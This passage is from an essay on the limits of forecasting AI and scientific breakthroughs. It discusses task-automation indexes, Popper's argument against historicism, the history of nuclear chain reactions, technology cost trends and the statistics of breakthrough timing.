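He also thought that AI would probably do work worthy of a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more steps that someone can check. It is not yet clear whether he was right. Noam Brown, an AI researcher now at OpenAI, was over 90% confident in 2017 that AI would not write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. With about a year and a half left, he said in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* that it was "not looking great" for his prediction. If Brown is wrong, novels will be another task that AI did early without an easy way to check the results.

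Some forecasts can't help us choose between the theories, because the theories predict the same thing. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, an unofficial summary of a talk at Stanford, Wei expects slow progress in plumbing and hairdressing. The summary also reports him saying that tasks easier for people are generally easier for AI, which is roughly the opposite of Moravec's view. If plumbing robots arrive late, that would be consistent with both views.

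Two recent indexes disagree, and testing them against each other could settle more of the question. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses Erdil's ideas to rate about 19,000 job tasks. A language model rated each task on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's algorithms are ahead of AI's. Management, science and engineering were rated the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least.

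Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead rated 17,951 tasks on how well they suit reinforcement learning. Their language model gave zero to any task that needs a body, about 44% of the total. It scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can check the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. The index for a task is

(average score − 1) / 9 × 100

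so an average of 7 gives about 67. Data entry clerks came top among occupations, at 76. Two other language models gave very similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.97, but models can agree and still share the same mistaken idea of what AI will find hard.

Managers as a group are among the most exposed workers in Schaal's index, but chief executives score low in the other index because their results are subjective and their surroundings are hard to simulate. Power plant operators score high in that index, since much of their work is monitoring with clear outcomes. If AI learns to run a control room well before it learns to make good decisions for a company, that would be evidence for the verifiability argument over the evolutionary one, provided laboratories had put similar effort into both.

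## Can the date of a breakthrough be known in principle?

Ranking tasks by their features can at best predict the order in which AI will become able to do them, not the dates. AlQuraishi thought nobody could have predicted when AlphaFold 2 would arrive because nobody knew what steps would lead to it. Several philosophers have gone further and argued that no amount of data would let anyone predict new knowledge.

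### Popper's argument

Karl Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history must unfold. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he reduced his case against them to five steps, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reprints. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
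2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history that serves as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the farming he knew and could not account for what people would later learn about growing food.

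The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof and offered one in a later book, *The Open Universe*. There he argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

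To be certain what answer it will print at the end of an hour-long calculation, a computer would have to work out the answer early, and then the answer would no longer be a future result. Popper applied the same reasoning to societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's book in the London Review of Books, called it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

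But forecasters don't need certainty, and they usually want to know when a result will come rather than what it will be. An engineer whose program checks a thousand cases a second knows that it will get through a million within 17 minutes, though she has no idea what it will find. Popper's proof also applies only to a predictor's own results, so it doesn't rule out one person predicting what another will discover, especially if the first person already knows the answer.

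Popper did allow for some forecasts. He thought science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these. He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which may stop when the conditions behind them change. He would have accepted METR's time horizons as a useful observation about recent years, but not as a basis for an unconditional forecast of 2028.

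### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). A Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and so invents the wheel. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, MacIntyre counted such "radical conceptual innovation" as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are people's inability to predict some of their own future actions, the way they respond to one another as players in a game do, and chance.

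MacIntyre's argument applies to things that nobody can yet describe, but people can describe a capability milestone before AI reaches it. Mathematicians, for example, have understood the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without being able to prove it. In 2010 a forecaster could sensibly have asked when a program would write a good school essay, but not when somebody would invent the network design that made it possible. The argument also doesn't justify leaving programming and mathematics out of Ng's 2016 table, since everyone knew what those were.

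David Deutsch, a physicist who admires Popper, makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). According to a review in Times Higher Education, he distinguishes prediction, which reasons from present knowledge, from prophecy, which fails to allow for knowledge that people don't yet have. In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch says that where new knowledge will significantly affect what happens, no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome. In his example, people in 1900 did not think the internet was unlikely, because they had not thought of it at all.

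If Deutsch is right, forecasters' probabilities about research should match the results only by luck. But the AI Digest respondents' ranges for 2025 contained the true value almost as often as the respondents claimed, which is hard to explain by luck alone. Deutsch could reply that scores a year ahead depend little on new knowledge. That may be true, but we can't tell from his distinction how far ahead new knowledge begins to matter.

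### Knowing that, without knowing how

The most common objection to Popper is that people can foresee a discovery without being able to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television but could not have invented it. A better objection, according to the essay, is that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what we don't know now, we can't know it now, but we might still correctly predict some of what people will later accept as knowledge.

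People foresaw television, but that doesn't show they could have predicted when it would be invented. Nuclear energy is a better test of whether a breakthrough can be dated, because the leading expert seemed to rule it out just before another physicist saw how to produce it.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, is remembered for calling the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine" in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. In the fuller wording given by Badash (1986), he said that anyone who thought atomic energy could be harnessed "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Taken literally, this was a true statement about 1933, not a forecast. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a press report in the Ashburton Guardian dated London, 11 September, left out the qualification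 and had him saying that experiments had shown hopes of harnessing atomic energy to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea of the nuclear chain reaction to later the same day, 12 September, while the blog post *what was done in physics today* (2014) dates it to 13 September. The story comes from Szilard's later recollections, so the exact day is less certain than the order of events.

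Szilard thought a neutron might strike a nucleus and release energy along with more neutrons, which would then strike other nuclei. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. Szilard didn't know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. Over the next five years he tried several without success, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, to suggest withdrawing it. That month chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard and Enrico Fermi showed in 1939 that uranium releases extra neutrons, and the first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech.

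So Szilard knew roughly how it would be done, which is more than the objection to Popper requires, and he still could not predict when. He was close to giving up when the missing discovery was made. A physicist in 1939 was in a much better position to predict the date, because the remaining work was mostly to purify materials and build something large enough.

The best early date for atomic power came from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and atomic engines come into use in 1953. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954. Wells had no measured trend or workable mechanism to base his dates on, and many novelists have put dates on many inventions, so his accuracy was probably luck.

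### Predicting progress without the details

One statistical reply to Popper is that thousands of small discoveries may have a regular combined effect even if each one is unpredictable. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many customers will die next year but not which ones.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies, including solar panels. They treated the cost of each as a random walk with drift:

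y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount, part of which carries over into the next year. They picked past dates, forecast later costs using only the data from before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This showed them how wide a forecast's range should be to reflect the real uncertainty.

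If we ignore the carry-over, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from having estimated the trend imperfectly, and it takes over once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

A cost target is a kind of milestone, so the formula can be used to estimate the error in a forecast of its date, without knowing which inventions will cut the costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) lists the drift and the size of the shocks for many products. Costs in the car industry and for phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical, fell at the same average rate of about 7% a year, which halves a cost in nine years. But the yearly shocks were about three times as large for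 the chemical. With roughly 20 years of data for each, the typical error in the date of the next halving would be a little over two years for cars and more than seven for the chemical.

Knowing future production improves cost forecasts less than one might expect. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date, but its errors were highly correlated with those of a simple time trend. An earlier comparison, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that errors grew in a regular way with the length of the forecast.

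Farmer and Lafond treat these as trends rather than laws, as Popper would insist, and their ranges reflect how often past trends strayed. Their evidence probably underrepresents failures and dead ends, because a technology has a long cost record only if people kept making it. Cost curves also describe products that already work, and in 1933 nuclear electricity had no price to extrapolate.

Simultaneous discovery is better evidence about first successes. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. A French team found the extra neutrons from uranium at about the same time as Szilard and Fermi. In protein folding, Xu and DeepMind both switched from predicting contacts to predicting distances for the 2018 contest.

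Such cases suggest that once the necessary tools and ideas are widely available, a discovery doesn't depend on one particular person. Without Szilard and Fermi, physicists would have learned of the extra neutrons in the same year. But until the discovery is made, it is hard to tell whether the last necessary tool or idea has arrived. The lists also include only simultaneous discoveries, some of which would happen by chance wherever many people work on the same problems.

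### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large. Across 38 trends from 21 case studies, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large, though many of these could have been quirks of sparse data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarized an almost identical set of 37 trends and counted ten events that had clearly caused a large jump.

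According to *a prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts found a large and clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the project chose cases that looked as though they might contain jumps. A separate, quicker count in the same post found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The author assumes that closer study would confirm a third of these, which would make the share 8%.

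A jump in a trend can still be easy to foresee. Two of the ten events are the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, which set records for ship size and bridge span. Anyone watching their construction would have known for years that the records were coming. By contrast, almost nobody outside the project expected the atomic bomb, another of the ten, in 1945.

Conversely, a result can surprise specialists without being much of a jump by this measure. Scores on the hardest protein targets had been rising by about 5 points a year before AlphaFold, and AlphaFold 2 raised them by 29 points in two years. That put them about four years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The jump would be larger if measured against the slower pace of the flat decade.

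### The range a perfect forecaster would give

Even with a complete understanding of the odds, a forecaster may be unable to name a narrow date. The simplest case is a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is always the same if it hasn't happened yet. This might describe a search where nobody can tell how close the searchers are. If the average wait is ten years, the probability that the breakthrough takes longer than t years is

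P(T > t) = e^(−t/10)

If a breakthrough has a constant rate of one per 10 years, the probability that it has not happened after t years is e^(−t/10). This probability falls to 0.9 at t = −10 × ln(0.9), or about 1 year, and to 0.1 at t = −10 × ln(0.1), or about 23 years. The central 80% range therefore runs from 1 to 23 years, even though the forecaster knows the rate exactly. The median is 6.9 years, and a forecaster who predicts the median will be off by 6.9 years on average. The most likely single year is always the next one, with a probability of only about 10%.

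Scoring one forecast doesn't show how good this forecaster is either. If asked whether the breakthrough will come within seven years, she should say 50%. Someone who knows nothing would also say 50%, and they would get the same Brier score. Her knowledge shows only over many questions. With 100 independent milestones of this kind, she would expect AI to reach 63 within ten years, and the actual number would nearly always fall between 53 and 73. This may partly explain why respondents to the 2016 survey predicted the number of milestones well but their order poorly.

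Real forecasters don't know the rate. Suppose one of them thinks the average wait is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 50 years. The table compares her range with the perfect forecaster's, and with the ranges for two situations in which the date is easier to predict.

| Situation | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, average wait known to be 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
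| Constant rate, average wait equally likely to be 2, 10 or 50 years | 6 months | 6 years | 61 years |
| Rate of 2% a year at the start, doubling every two years | 3 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| Ten known steps in a row, each taking one year on average | 6 years | 10 years | 14 years |

Not knowing the rate nearly triples the width of the range and changes what the forecaster should conclude from years without success. If the rate is known and constant, the expected further wait after ten years without success is still ten years. If the rate is unknown, those ten years are evidence that the problem is hard, and in this example the expected further wait rises from 21 years to 37.

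Cheaper computers, larger budgets and more researchers can raise the rate, making a breakthrough more likely each year than the year before. The breakthrough is then unlikely to come at once or to take very long, so the range shrinks from 22 years to about 8. But the forecaster now has to know how fast the rate is rising. If the rate doubles every four years instead of every two, the median moves from 7 years to 11.

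The last row describes a project whose steps people already know. Relative to its length, each step is as random as the single discovery in the first row, but early finishes in some steps partly offset delays in others. This is a mathematical reason to expect more accurate dates for AlQuraishi's engineering problems than for his scientific ones. It holds only if the list of steps is complete and the delays are independent. One missing step of unknown length would bring back most of the uncertainty.

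### Knowable to whom?

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player without a head start in October 2015. The win was still secret in December, so anyone outside DeepMind who asked then whether a program would do this by 2020 was asking about something that had already happened.

In nuclear physics the secrecy lasted much longer. The American government kept its 1942 reactor secret until 1945, so an educated reader in 1944 could still have believed that Rutherford was right. But outsiders could sometimes infer what they weren't told. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

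Popper's limit does not apply to this kind of ignorance, because someone already has the knowledge but hasn't shared it. If a laboratory reports its internal results as they come in, outsiders can forecast about as well as its own staff.

The staff don't always know what will work either, as the first AlphaFold team found in 2018, and they may know little about their competitors. Their advantage is largest in the months between a first success and its announcement, and it shrinks quickly for results further in the future.

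### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also affect the event it describes. McDonough argues that Marx helped prevent the revolution he predicted, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's faults and correct them. This argument cannot be tested. Wattenberg (1993) writes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Szilard took Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as a personal challenge. If so, the forecast increased the effort to prove it wrong. It probably had little effect on the date, though, because the chemists who discovered fission were not responding to Rutherford.

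Accurate forecasts may still be possible despite this feedback. In 1954, three years before his predictions about chess and theorems, Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even when voters react to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. The pollster has to find the forecast that will be right after voters have reacted to it.

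The same method works for dates. Suppose that nearer forecasts attract more money, so that a published forecast of F years makes a milestone arrive in 8 + F/2 years. If the forecast were 30 years, the milestone would arrive in 23 years, and if it were 10, the milestone would arrive in 13. But a forecast of 16 years would be correct, since 8 + 16/2 = 16.

If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no date a forecaster can publish that would prove correct. For example, a government might halt research for 20 years if the published forecast is ten years or less, and otherwise leave research alone, in which case the milestone would arrive in eight years. Any forecast of ten years or less would then delay the milestone to 28 years, and any longer forecast would let it arrive in eight, so every published date would be wrong. The forecaster could still know the date if she kept it to herself,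 so this limit applies only to announcing a forecast.

### What more information could fix

Laboratories can reduce some uncertainty about dates by sharing results, and researchers can do so by collecting records of how long similar problems took. Both would narrow the estimate of the hazard rate. Other uncertainty can't be removed in advance because it concerns facts that don't exist yet. Before DeepMind had decided whether to enter the 2022 protein contest, no survey of its staff could have revealed the decision, though the staff might have estimated the odds better than outsiders did.

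The luck involved in the discovery itself is harder to classify. Maynard Smith thought of an event as random if it is not efficient "at present" to investigate its causes, and suspected that Popper would replace "at present" with "ever". On Maynard Smith's view, the 23-year end of the perfect forecaster's range reflects the effort it would take to learn more about the searchers, their ideas and their equipment. Tiny differences in the present can lead to very large differences later, a point that Maynard Smith accepts and that supports Popper's view. For example, a conversation that nobody could have foreseen may determine whether a researcher tries a promising idea this spring or three years from now.

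Forecasters can't settle that disagreement, but they can test how much of their own uncertainty is reducible. One way is to give some of them extra information, such as a laboratory's internal results, and see whether they can narrow their date ranges while the true dates still fall inside as often as claimed. If they can, their ranges had been wider because they lacked that information. A failure would show only that this information didn't help them predict the date, and other information still might.
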